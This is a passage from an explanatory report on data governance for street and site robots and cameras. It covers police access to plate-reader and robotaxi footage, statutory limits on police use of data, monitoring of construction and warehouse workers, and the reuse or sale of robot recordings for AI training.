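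A log also does not show who finally received the information. An officer can run a search as a favour for someone without access and pass on the answer by phone. The San Mateo jury called this "side-sharing" and found no technical control that prevents it. In San Francisco, Lew could not tell which of the 299 searches had found a car. "We don't know what was actually disseminated," he said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

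Rules can leave a gap here as well. The San Francisco Police Department's *ALPR Data Searches*, a bulletin to officers, forbids searches at the request of federal agencies. But when federal officers are helping with a San Francisco case, a local officer may tell them there is a lead and bring them along, without giving them the plate data. This is a sensible way to catch a murderer, but the log would contain only an ordinary search by a San Francisco officer, with no record of the federal involvement.

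Flock is right that every search leaves a permanent record, but the record doesn't show what officers do with the results. In April 2026 the company added a tool that looks for unusual patterns, which may expose some sharing outside official channels. An auditor can learn more by asking a few officers what they did with their results, or by asking a federal agency's local office which forces had helped it. For the pavement robot, an auditor can similarly ask the parking office how it learned about a particular car.

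### What followed the breaches

In February 2025 Flock turned nationwide sharing off by default in California. It removed the option there in March, and in June it blocked new links between California agencies and forces in other states. It left existing links in place but urged customers to review them, and most customers ended theirs. By August 2026 the city of El Cajon was the only California agency still sharing outside the state, and the attorney general was suing the city. A supplier's new default protects new customers first, so older customers need to check what they switched on years ago.

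*Flock Safety mandates new audits for license-plate camera searches* (Minor, Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reported that the company went further on 13 August 2026 and made audits compulsory. The company can also now suspend a user on reasonable suspicion, before establishing a violation. Its reply to the San Mateo jury, *Independent Grand Jury Report Highlights Flock's Commitment to Responsible ALPR Technology*, stressed that legal responsibility rests with each police agency. The jury had reached the same conclusion, which gives agencies a good reason to want stronger contract terms.

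Police departments mostly punished individuals and tightened their rules. Georgia agencies have fired or arrested dozens of officers over alleged misuse. Gwinnett County, for example, arrested and fired three officers and changed how its officers access the system, according to CBS News' *3 Gwinnett County police officers fired, arrested*. Atlanta began monthly audits and now requires outside agencies to go through authorised officers instead of searching the system themselves.

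Mountain View ended its contract after finding violations, and Santa Cruz, Los Altos Hills and Santa Clara County also stopped using plate readers. The Washington researchers listed seven more places that had cancelled or suspended contracts by October 2025, including Austin and Syracuse. But as of August 2026, every San Mateo County agency that had debated leaving Flock had stayed. Some police there believed that wide sharing helped them catch criminals who cross city limits, while others thought it would solve few extra crimes and lose them public support. In April 2026, the number of agencies with access to local plate data ranged from three in Woodside to 357 in Burlingame.

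Cameras can stay up after a city ends its contract. After Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its agreement, Flock reinstalled its cameras, and the city covered them up. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology site often critical of Flock, reported that other cities were putting garbage bags over theirs. A better contract would set a removal date and a daily charge for each camera still up after it.

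## Answering requests from the police

An access log records only searches by people with accounts. Police usually have no account with the company that operates a delivery robot or robotaxi, so they have to ask for its recordings. A site manager may take the call and have to respond while a detective waits on the line, so an operator should settle its procedure before the first request arrives.

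### Five questions, in order

1. Is the request voluntary, or does it come with a subpoena or a warrant? The operator should ask for the document and check who issued it.
2. Does it name an incident or sweep an area? "The collision outside 14 Mill Street at 3.10 pm" names an incident. "All video from the town centre on Saturday" takes in everybody who went shopping.
3. Can the operator narrow it? It can offer fewer machines, a shorter period or one camera, and blur people who have nothing to do with the case.
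4. Can the operator tell the person concerned? A robotaxi company knows who booked the ride and can write to them unless a court forbids it. A delivery firm doesn't know the names of passers-by, but it can publish a notice giving the street and the hour.
5. Will the request appear in a published report? Staff should record each request on the day it arrives, including the ones they refuse.

When somebody is in immediate danger, an operator can reasonably hand over what the police need first and deal with the other questions afterwards.

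The first question has the largest legal consequences. In the United States, the three kinds of request work roughly as follows, though details vary by state.

| | Voluntary request | Subpoena | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A police officer | A prosecutor, court or grand jury, often with no judge reviewing it first | A judge |
| What police must show beforehand | Nothing | Usually nothing, but the material must be relevant to a case or investigation | Probable cause: sworn facts that give good reason to expect evidence of a crime |
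| How specific it must be | No rule | Not unreasonably broad or burdensome | It must describe what the police may search and take |
| How an operator can resist | Say no | Ask a court to cancel or narrow it before the deadline | Ask the judge to change it, but otherwise comply |

An American company may generally give police its own street video without any of these documents, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and does not stop a private company from volunteering what it holds. An EU operator needs a legal basis to do the same, usually a national statute.

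Narrowing a request can matter more than the type of document used to make it. If each of the fleet's 100 delivery robots passes 2,000 people in a ten-hour day, ten minutes of video from one robot shows about 33 people. Three hours of video from the whole fleet shows 60,000 appearances, nearly all by people the detective has no interest in.

### Serve Robotics and the attempted robot theft

Serve Robotics uses robots to deliver meals for Uber Eats in Los Angeles. In February 2023, two men tried to steal one of the robots in Hollywood. It got away, and the men were arrested and convicted. A reporter obtained the company's correspondence with the police through a public-records request and published it that September in 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*.

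In March the employee who had been driving the robot remotely emailed a video file to an officer. In July, after a subpoena, the company uploaded the robot's footage with a letter stating what the robot had cost. 404 Media describes the March email as proactive. Aduke Thelwell, the company's head of communications, said that police had asked for the video before the company deleted it. On either account, the first handover was voluntary, because it came months before the exchange about the subpoena.

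The emails also show that the company wanted a closer relationship with the police. In August 2022 a consultant working for Serve asked to meet officers in five neighbourhoods, and an officer told colleagues to make sure two captains got in touch that day. Police visited the company's office and wrote of working "in partnership". In January 2023 a Serve executive told a sergeant that a driver had repeatedly rammed a robot, that the company had video, and that he wanted to discuss a process for such cases. Meanwhile, the chief executive, Ali Kashani, wrote in a blog post that earning public trust meant "not using robots for surveillance". It mentioned the attempted theft and the report to police, but omitted the subpoena and the fact that the company had given police the footage.

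Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher, expected the company to keep sharing video unless it adopted very specific policies. He asked whether it would refuse if police wanted it to watch a particular area. Detective Chica Estrella, who worked on the case, replied that without the video there was "no way of identifying the perpetrators", and that partnership solves more crimes.

Gizmodo's *Privacy Fears Abound After Uber Eats Delivery Bot Shares Video Footage* called the theft incident fairly innocuous but raised concerns about later investigations. Malwarebytes' *Food delivery robots give captured video footage to police* (2023) said it was reasonable for a company to supply evidence about its own property, but described the contacts with police as more worrying.

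The defenders are right about the theft, because guarding against theft is one reason delivery robots have cameras, so this use was close to the original purpose. The emails that mention video also concern damage to the company's robots, and the company doesn't offer the police general street footage in any of the published emails. Los Angeles police said they knew of no similar incidents.

But the critics identified a gap. The policy that Malwarebytes quotes covers when the company will report vandalism or theft of its robots, which it limits to violent incidents and serious crime. It does not cover police requests for a robot's video of other crimes, such as a stabbing across the road. A company that says its robots are not for surveillance should also publish how it responds to such requests.

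### Robotaxi video of other people's crimes

Police have used search warrants to request footage from robotaxi companies. For a report reprinted in The Star as *Eyes everywhere* (2023), Bloomberg reviewed court documents from San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, and found nine warrants for footage from Waymo and one for footage from Cruise, then a rival. The cases included burglaries, aggravated assaults, hit-and-runs and a murder, and most did not involve the car that recorded the footage.

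A murder investigation in San Francisco shows how broad a warrant can be. In December 2021 somebody shot and killed Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver. Detectives saw on surveillance video that several Waymo cars had passed at about the same time as a grey Dodge Charger they suspected the killer was driving. A sergeant swore that he believed the Waymo cars had video of the suspect's vehicle and the crime scene, and asked for hours of footage. A judge quickly approved the warrant, and Waymo supplied the footage.

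The cars had not filmed the Charger. Police solved the case without their footage and a court convicted Clifford Stokes of the murder, but the detectives still had hours of video of other people going about their morning. The warrant was based on little more than the cars having been nearby. An operator could answer a similar warrant by first checking its own trip records, then offering only the minutes when a car had a view of the relevant street.

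In another case, the video helped the suspect. A teenager in Mesa, Arizona, said a man had tried to force her into his vehicle as she was getting into a Waymo. Detective Trisha Jackson remembered a police flyer about the cars' footage and asked the company how to get a warrant. The video contradicted the teenager's account, and Jackson closed the case after finding no evidence of a crime. If Waymo had not kept the footage, the man might have remained a suspect for much longer.

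The Mesa flyer suggests that police departments were already teaching officers to see the cars as a source of evidence. San Francisco did the same in a training document with a section headed "Investigations", according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*. Footage from one camera can also lead police to another. In one San Francisco hit-and-run, officers watching home security video saw a Waymo drive past the scene, so they knew to ask Waymo next.

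Police have not always accepted Waymo's blurring. Two of the San Francisco warrants, both in burglary cases, mentioned the company's "fogging" of its footage and demanded "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings.

In 2025 a Waymo in Los Angeles filmed a human driver hitting a pedestrian and fleeing. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reported that police posted the clip on YouTube to ask the public to identify the driver. The video was still labeled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". According to Criminal Legal News, the police had obtained a warrant. This is close to the best case for police access, since the request concerned one collision and a driver who had left an injured person in the road. But once police publish a clip, anyone can copy it, so an operator should agree on cropping and blurring before handing over the video.

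That summer, demonstrators in Los Angeles vandalised Waymo cars during protests against immigration raids, apparently because they feared that police could use the recordings. The fear was understandable, given the hit-and-run clip and San Diego police's use of streetlight video after the 2020 protests, but NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* found no evidence that police had used Waymo's recordings to identify the demonstrators.

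Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has promised to challenge, limit or reject requests without valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. The company's privacy policy is less strict. The August 2026 version lists "enforceable governmental requests" among the reasons Waymo uses personal data, but the passage on disclosure covers any "governmental request". Waymo may well keep to Mawakana's stricter rule, but riders could more easily hold it to that rule if the policy used the same words.

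### When the company calls the police

On 6 July 2026, Waymo contacted police in San Mateo, California, without being asked. A company representative told them that two passengers looked drunk on the interior camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window. The company stopped the car in a shopping-centre car park and told the passengers that the car was having problems, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). About half a dozen officers surrounded the car. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens* describes a police video in which officers approach with guns drawn.

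The passengers were two 15-year-old boys with an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft water beads. Police released them to their parents and asked Waymo for the interior video to help decide whether the boys would face charges. The department then joked on Facebook that Waymo knew where people's teenagers were.

Anyone who sees what looks like a gun firing from a moving car should call the police, and the representative had described the weapon's recoil. San Mateo police called the detention "wholly appropriate". Two months later Waymo alerted San Francisco police to another car, and officers arrested two juveniles with a loaded AR-style rifle, according to *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026). A rule against such calls would have prevented that alert. But the San Mateo call also brought armed officers to two boys with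 a toy, so callers need to say precisely what the camera does and doesn't show.

Accounts of how Waymo noticed the boys differ. Police told NPR that the company's systems had detected the behaviour and triggered a safety response. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) attributes the detection to remote monitors. Waymo did not explain. Under its published rule, support staff may review video after somebody reports an issue, and may watch live "in more urgent circumstances". Software that analyses every ride for signs of trouble would monitor every passenger all the time, which is a much larger function than a worker opening a camera after an alarm. Passengers can't judge the arrangement without knowing which of the two Waymo uses.

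Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compared the cameras to a taxi driver who glances in the mirror, and thought some supervision makes sense. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet-ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that a car with nobody else in it feels private. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, noted that carriers may already have legal duties to report danger or protect people. He thought it would be a problem if companies used those duties as "a pretext" for gathering identifiable data for unspecified future uses.

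A company should decide separately whether to report an emergency and whether to hand over the recording later. It can tell the police straight away that a passenger seems to have a gun. Once officers find that the gun is a toy, the danger is over, and the company can require a warrant for the video as it would for any other footage. Without this separation, emergency exceptions are easy to apply too broadly. In 2022 Amazon revealed that it had given the police video from its Ring doorbells in emergencies without the owners' permission, and lawmakers criticized the practice.

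### What the published counts hide

Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them. NPR reports that the figure covers all of Google's platforms, including Waymo. It doesn't show how many requests were for robotaxi video, because it also includes requests about email accounts and search histories.

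| Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Nearly 290,000 requests to Google, first half of 2025 | Waymo's share, and how much video it released |
| Nine warrants for Waymo and one for Cruise, by June 2023 | Sealed warrants, other places, and any request made without a warrant |
| No similar incidents known to Los Angeles police, 2023 | Other police forces, and video that companies volunteered without an incident report |

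Even an accurate count of requests can mislead. If a delivery firm answers ten requests, each for ten minutes of video from one robot, it releases about 330 appearances. If a second firm answers one request for three hours of video from its whole fleet, it releases 60,000 appearances but reports a tenth as many requests.

A more useful report would show, for each city, how many voluntary requests, subpoenas, warrants and emergency requests the company received, and how often it refused or narrowed them. It would also give the hours of video released, the number of people notified and how often the company contacted police first. Small numbers might identify an investigation, so the company could delay publication by six months. A city can require this report in the permit that allows the robots on its pavements.

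### Barring the police by statute

The limits described so far depend on a company or a judge refusing a request. Legislators can go further and prevent either from releasing the data. Two systems, neither of them a robot, show what happens with and without such a law. Both recorded people's movements for a narrow purpose and then attracted police interest.

Germany has charged heavy trucks by distance on its motorways since 2005. Most trucks carry a unit that works out their route by satellite, and cameras over the road check for vehicles that have not paid. The original toll law allowed the use of this data only for the toll. In 2003, while the system was still being prepared, a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless let investigators obtain toll data. Parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. When investigators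 tried again, a regional court in Magdeburg refused in 2006 under the new wording.

Serious crimes then increased the pressure to relax the ban. Between 2008 and 2013 a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. The law barred federal police from searching the toll data, so they set up their own number-plate readers on several stretches of road, compared the plates with the places where bullets had struck, and caught him. The head of the federal police called for access to the toll records. Police had not used the toll data, but their own readers had still recorded many innocent drivers, though only for this investigation and at chosen sites.

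In 2016, a man murdered a jogger in Endingen, in south-western Germany. Police linked the crime to the murder of a student in Kufstein, Austria, in 2014. Austrian law allowed investigators to use truck-toll records, which helped them identify the killer, a truck driver, and German police arrested him in 2017. German law would not have allowed them to use German toll data. If police are completely barred from using such data, some investigations like this one will take longer or fail.

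The German ban was still in force in early 2025. The coalition government that took office that May had agreed to let police use number-plate readers that store what they record, which could give investigators similar information without using the toll data. Anyone citing the ban as a model should check the current text of sections 4 and 7 of the federal toll act, the Bundesfernstraßenmautgesetz.

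In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other, so that health officials could trace Covid-19 infections. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing, but did not write that limit into law. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code. They had already tried to do so in a murder investigation, but got nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app on his phone. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the system, admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise.

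After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law gave police less access than they had held under their general power a month earlier, but more than people had been told about when they signed up. When the government wound the system down in 2023, it deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

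In both countries, a general police power overrode limits on how data could be used until legislators explicitly addressed that power. The Gummersbach court and the Singapore police were not held back by rules that restricted data to toll purposes and contact tracing, respectively. A ban on police use of robot video would therefore have to name seizure, subpoenas and warrants. If legislators want exceptions, they should list them before the robots start work, while people can still object or stay away.

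A city council usually can't enact such a bar for its own pavement robot, because a local rule cannot override a state or national law on criminal procedure. It can still forbid voluntary handovers, require staff to contest requests that cover a whole area, and delete video so soon that most requests arrive too late. Early deletion can also hinder investigations. When San Francisco detectives asked Waymo for cabin video of the yoga studio burglar, the company had already deleted it.

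## Using site and warehouse machines to watch workers

An employer doesn't need a warrant to look at pictures from its own machines. Workers are also easier to identify than passers-by, because the employer knows who was on shift. They have more to lose, too, if someone uses the pictures against them.

### From measuring walls to checking helmets

Builders regularly photograph their sites to track progress. A person or a robot carries a 360-degree camera along the same route each time, and software links every picture to a time and a place on the floor plan. Because the camera records in every direction, it also captures anyone working nearby. Suppose a builder orders a daily survey to see how many walls the plasterers have finished. A picture from 10.12 on Tuesday shows a wall and, beside it, a plasterer sitting on a bucket. Staff can now tell where he was and that he wasn't plastering or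 wearing a helmet at that moment.

A picture of a plasterer resting is poor evidence that he is lazy. Suppose 100 plasterers each rest for a tenth of the day, and the camera passes each one once a day at a random moment. After 20 working days, about 13 will appear at rest in four or more pictures, although all 100 rested equally. A manager who ranked them by these pictures would penalize some of them for differences caused by chance.

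The American company DroneDeploy sells software that processes pictures from drones, ground robots and 360-degree cameras. Its Progress AI product reports how much work each building trade has completed. Its Safety AI product searches the same kind of pictures for breaches of US workplace-safety rules. It covers ten categories of hazard, including falls, ladders and fire. It also checks whether "each person captured" has a hard hat, safety glasses, high-visibility clothing, gloves and closed-toe shoes.

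The project's safety team receives a report by seven the next morning with a cropped picture of each hazard, a description and its position on the floor plan. The company's administrators and the project's coordinators decide who is on that team. The published list of the report's contents does not include names, and DroneDeploy does not describe any face recognition. But a foreman will usually recognise a member of his own crew in the picture, and others can compare the place and time with the shift plan.

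DroneDeploy's Safety AI is off by default on each project. Once a customer has it, the company can run it on past surveys, so pictures taken in January to measure plastering can become a safety record in June. If a coordinator switches it off, earlier findings remain visible to the people who had access. DroneDeploy's *Safety AI* recommends the reports for "compliance tracking, subcontractor accountability and incident review". Accountability here mainly concerns firms, but a subcontractor may be one self-employed worker.

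DroneDeploy can also mask people if the customer asks for it. According to DroneDeploy's *Privacy Mode*, the feature lowers the resolution of faces and bodies in 360-degree surveys and may miss people who are far away, behind glass or inside vehicles. The help pages don't explain whether the cropped pictures in safety reports are also masked. OpenSpace, a rival, offers no face blurring in its field notes or LiDAR scans. It makes the customer responsible for getting permission from the people recorded, and suggests posting a notice or taking pictures outside working hours.

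### Walking robots by night and by day

The American builder Turner Construction avoids most of the problem by photographing progress on large data-centre sites overnight, after the workers have gone home. It uses Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and the pictures still show which walls are finished.

Other builders want the robot around while people work. Retail Customer Experience's *Robodog on patrol at Long Island construction site* (2025) describes a Spot that Suffolk Construction used at a hospital site to improve workers' safety. According to the article, the robot saved about an hour of labour, and a Suffolk employee said it excited people about coming to work. Some workers evidently enjoy having the robot there, and an employer can fairly mention this when consulting them.

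Software can change what the robot does when it meets someone. The Robot Report describes patrol missions that Boston Dynamics designed for off hours and sensitive areas. If Spot detects a person, it stops, turns on its lights, takes ordinary and thermal pictures, sends an alert and walks on. These settings may catch a cable thief at night, but on a day shift they would photograph each worker the robot detected on its route.

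Staff can also ask a wider range of questions about the pictures. In April 2026 Boston Dynamics added Google's Gemini models to its inspection software, which can now answer questions such as whether a door is open or something has spilled, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026). An employer should decide in writing whether anyone may ask such software about people. Boston Dynamics offers automatic face blurring for the robot's pictures, but only if the customer turns it on.

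### Fewer accidents, or more pressure

More than 1,000 American construction workers die on the job each year, according to NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer*. This is a strong argument for using survey pictures to improve safety. A safety manager cannot visit every floor of every site each day, but a camera already surveying the site can show a missing guardrail. If a worker died in a fall there, the company would find it hard to justify having the picture and choosing not to look at it.

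How quickly a report arrives determines which hazards it can help with. DroneDeploy's help page gives an average of about 14 hours from upload to report for a full survey, although its product page advertises reports "typically within minutes". An overnight report can prevent a fall from a missing guardrail, because the guardrail is probably still missing the next morning. A worker who had no helmet may be wearing one by then, and the report can only lead to a conversation or a punishment.

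DroneDeploy advertises a figure of 95% for its software, calling it both "accuracy" and "confidence" without defining either. If it means that 95 of every 100 alerts are right, few people will be falsely accused. But if it means that the software judges 95% of people correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 people it checks have no helmet, it would find about 47 of them and wrongly flag about 47 of the other 950, so about half of its alerts would be false. Chen Feng, a researcher at New York University, warns that such software still struggles with spatial reasoning and unusual cases, and needs human oversight.

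DroneDeploy's product and help pages do not report any change in accident rates, and a single site would probably have too few injuries to show one. American builders record roughly 2.3 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so a site with 200 workers can expect about five. If the software prevented a fifth of them, the site would have one fewer injury, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company with dozens of sites could introduce the software at half of them first and compare injury rates between the two groups. A smaller company could measure how many hours guardrails stay missing before and after introducing it.

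The best evidence of pressure on workers comes from studies of monitoring in general. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. The analysis did not test robots on building sites, where workers may feel differently about a helmet check than about a count of keystrokes.

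Images collected for safety can also be used to monitor productivity. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Video analytics*, a guide for employers, recommends software that spots missing helmets and vests, and says it can also find bottlenecks in material deliveries. Clearing those bottlenecks helps everyone on the site, but a manager who looks for delays will eventually start watching the workers near them.

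### Amazon's warehouse scanners

French authorities have ruled in detail on how far an employer can use work data to measure workers' performance. The case is only a comparison, because it concerns handheld scanners, not robots. Amazon's French warehouse staff scan each item they store, pick or pack. Amazon used the data to manage stock and orders, and also to calculate each worker's quality, productivity and idle time. Line managers could see these figures in real time, according to BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*.

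On 27 December 2023 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined the Amazon subsidiary €32 million (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). It accepted that Amazon's heavy workload could justify the scanners, but objected to three indicators and to keeping all the data and statistics for 31 days. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'Etat, which ruled on 23 December 2025. The court's reasons in the table come from PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

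| Subject | The regulator, 2023 | The Conseil d'Etat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun": the worker stores an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it monitored work to the nearest second | Lawful, because it looked for storage errors in one task and did not set a pace |
| "Idle time": the scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any pause | Lawful, because it ignored shorter pauses and did not govern legal breaks |
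| "Latency": the scanner is inactive for between one and ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covered only the moments around scheduled breaks |
| Keeping every indicator for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |
| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

The court found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude too far on workers' privacy and health, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). Legal commentary from before the appeal is therefore out of date on this point. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, for example, said the regulator's decision confirmed that Amazon's surveillance was illegitimate.

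Amazon lost on data storage because it could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. It used the data to reassign and coach workers, plan shifts and assess performance. The regulator thought live data and, for example, weekly totals for each worker would be enough. During the investigation Amazon cut the period to seven days and raised the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, according to Shoosmiths' *Employee monitoring costs Amazon €32m*.

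Amazon did not contest the other breaches. Until April 2020 it did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. Its notices about video cameras left out required information, and several people viewed the video through one shared account with a weak password. On a building site, a shared account would make it impossible to tell whether a safety officer or a line manager had opened a picture.

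On this reasoning, a French employer could probably defend an alert about a worker standing under a crane's load, but would find it much harder to defend keeping a month of location data on every worker in case it proved useful.

### What an employer must do before launch

European employers rarely rely on workers' consent to monitoring, because a worker who fears for his job cannot freely refuse. Most claim a legitimate interest in it, as Amazon did, so they must show that the monitoring is necessary and that workers' rights do not outweigh that interest. If the pictures were collected for another purpose, the new use must also be compatible with that purpose.

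Monitoring can be useful without being necessary. In 2024 the British regulator ordered Serco Leisure and its associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because identity cards or fobs could do the same job. Similarly, using a site survey to check helmets may be unnecessary on a row of six houses, where a supervisor at the gate could check them just as well, but necessary on a 40-storey tower.

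Workers also need to know about the monitoring before it starts. A useful notice states what the machine looks for, who sees the result and whether it can lead to discipline. For drones, the ICO's *Commercial use of drones* adds that recording should not be continuous unless necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed a narrow exception to prior notice, which would not cover a routine helmet check. In 2019 it accepted ten days of hidden filming in a Spanish supermarket where managers had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft by staff.

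Consultation rules differ more from country to country.

| Place | Duty to consult staff or their representatives |
|---|---|
| France | Companies with at least 50 staff must inform and consult the elected staff committee before they decide to introduce means of monitoring employees |
| Germany | Where a works council exists, it must agree to any technical device that can monitor behaviour or performance, or a conciliation board decides |
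| Britain | The regulator expects employers to seek workers' views during an impact assessment unless there is a good reason not to |
| United States | No general duty. Employers with a recognised union usually have to bargain before they install hidden cameras |

The German rule is the best of these at catching function creep early. The law refers to devices "designed" to monitor workers, but German courts ask whether a device can monitor them, whatever the employer intends. A works council can therefore negotiate limits on a camera robot when the company buys it to measure walls. In France, an employer that bought the robot only to survey progress might not consult staff until somebody proposes the helmet check.

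The EU's AI Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on those workers. Software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour can be high-risk, though it is debatable whether software that only counts helmets is. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so employers should check the current date.

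### Keeping safety apart from discipline

An employer can build the separation into the machine's settings, and each setting has a cost.

| Setting | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey after hours | Pictures of most workers | Nobody can use the survey to check helmets or working methods |
| Check structures but not people | A list of workers without helmets | Supervisors have to check helmets in person |
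| Report weekly counts for each area, without pictures | Naming individuals | Staff cannot look at a picture to see whether an alert was right |
| Give access only to safety staff | Use of the pictures in appraisals | Line managers hear about problems later |
| Analyse new surveys only | A search through months of old pictures | The company cannot see earlier trends |

Suppliers already offer some of these choices. According to DroneDeploy's *Customization for Safety AI*, a customer can stop the software from flagging a type of risk on a particular project.

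Managers can often fix a safety problem using counts alone, without workers' names. Suppose the weekly report shows that 12 of 80 people seen at the loading bay had no high-visibility vest, compared with 3 of 90 elsewhere. The safety manager goes to look, finds that the vests hang at the other end of the site, and moves the rack. But a count can still identify someone if only one electrician works in an area, so the report should leave out any area with fewer than, say, ten people.

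American employers have a legal reason to resist completely separating safety data from discipline. An employer fined because a worker broke a safety rule can argue that the misconduct was unpreventable, but generally only if it looked for violations and enforced its rules when it found them. A company that knew from its counts that many people worked without harnesses, and never disciplined anyone, would struggle to make that argument. Workers also have an interest in stopping a colleague who keeps removing guardrails.

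Under one workable rule, a software alert can lead to a repair, a briefing or a visit, but a worker can be disciplined only if a supervisor saw the breach in person. The employer can agree exceptions in advance with staff representatives, such as for the deliberate removal of a guardrail or an investigation after a serious accident. An auditor can check whether the rule is being followed by searching a year's disciplinary files for survey pictures, floor-plan positions or times that match the robot's route.

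## Reusing recordings to train AI models or to sell

Training AI models is probably the most common way for companies to reuse recordings, because many robots steer with software trained on what earlier robots filmed. A worker will probably never hear that an engineer trained software on a survey picture, whereas a manager who disciplines the worker over the same picture creates a file that an auditor can find later.

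Robots make mistakes in situations they have rarely met, known as edge cases. A delivery robot that has passed 100,000 pedestrians may have seen only a few guide dogs, and the next one may confuse it. Serve Robotics says in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, that it expects its robots to improve with more training data, including "new edge cases encountered every day by our operating fleet". In the second quarter of 2026, its robots were available for about 9,800 hours a day, counting those in hospitals (Serve Robotics, 2026). If each robot passed 200 people an hour, like the delivery robots in the earlier example, the company would record almost 2 million appearances a day.

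Other AI developers want the same material. Unlike phone videos, which show what people chose to film, a robot's recordings cover an ordinary street for hours and include laser measurements and the robot's own movements. That combination is useful for teaching machines how people, doors and traffic move.

### Three uses behind one phrase

A contract that lets the supplier use recordings "to improve our services" can cover three very different uses. For the pavement-survey robot, they would look like this:

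| Use | Example | Link to the survey | Who gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the robot's own navigation | The supplier studies kerbs where the robot got stuck | Close | The city, and pedestrians the robot might hit | Staff and contractors look at bystanders |
| Training another product | The supplier uses the street video to develop a security camera | Weak | The supplier and its other customers | Residents help to build something that watches them |
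| Licensing to others | The supplier sells copies of the video to an AI developer | Very weak | The supplier, and the city if it gets a lower price | The city cannot check what the buyer does |

The case for the first use is strong, especially for disabled people. Serve acknowledges that incidents between pavement robots and people with disabilities have led some places to ban or restrict the machines. A robot trained on recordings of many wheelchairs should get out of their way sooner. Under the EU's compatibility test, a supplier could argue that better steering is part of doing the survey properly, but it would still have to limit what it keeps. Covering people in grey is the best choice for the survey itself, but it would hide where they are looking, which can help software predict whether someone is about to step off the kerb.

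The second use is easy to confuse with the first when one company makes several machines. In January 2026 Serve bought Diligent Robotics, whose Moxi robots carry medicines and samples around hospitals, and expects to combine the two companies' technology. Lessons from crowded pavements may well help a robot in a hospital corridor. Using hospital recordings to improve meal-delivery robots is more sensitive, because patients have not agreed to it, and a hospital should rule it out in its contract.

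### Selling the recordings

Serve Robotics licenses video and LiDAR data to AI companies, which use it to train their own models, according to its annual report. The company says this business is new and that it has limited experience with it. Its 2025 results list software and data licensing among its growing sources of revenue. A copy of the company's filing on edgar.tools defines "data monetization revenue" as fees that customers pay for the transfer of data the fleet collects.

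Outsiders can't tell how much Serve earns from data, because its results for the second quarter of 2026 divide revenue of $3.2 million into fleet services and software services, without a separate line for data. Serve lost $64 million in the same three months. Losses like that give a company an obvious reason to sell data its robots collect anyway, since each extra sale costs little.

In its annual report, Serve also warns investors that large technology companies may push for lower prices, broader usage rights or exclusivity, and that it cannot guarantee its contracts will prevent every unauthorised use. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such warnings, but pressure for broader rights is a plausible route to function creep, because a seller that starts with a narrow licence might accept a broader one to keep a customer.

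TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Serve's rival Coco gives OpenAI access to real-world data from its robots to help train OpenAI's models, and uses OpenAI's technology in return. Because a company can trade its recordings without being paid, a city contract that bans only the "sale" of data would not cover an exchange like this one. The contract should cover any transfer.

### The Chicago lawsuits

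On 9 October 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions against Coco and Serve in Cook County. The customers allege that the companies' robots scanned their faces and hands without the written notice and consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*). No court has ruled on the claims.

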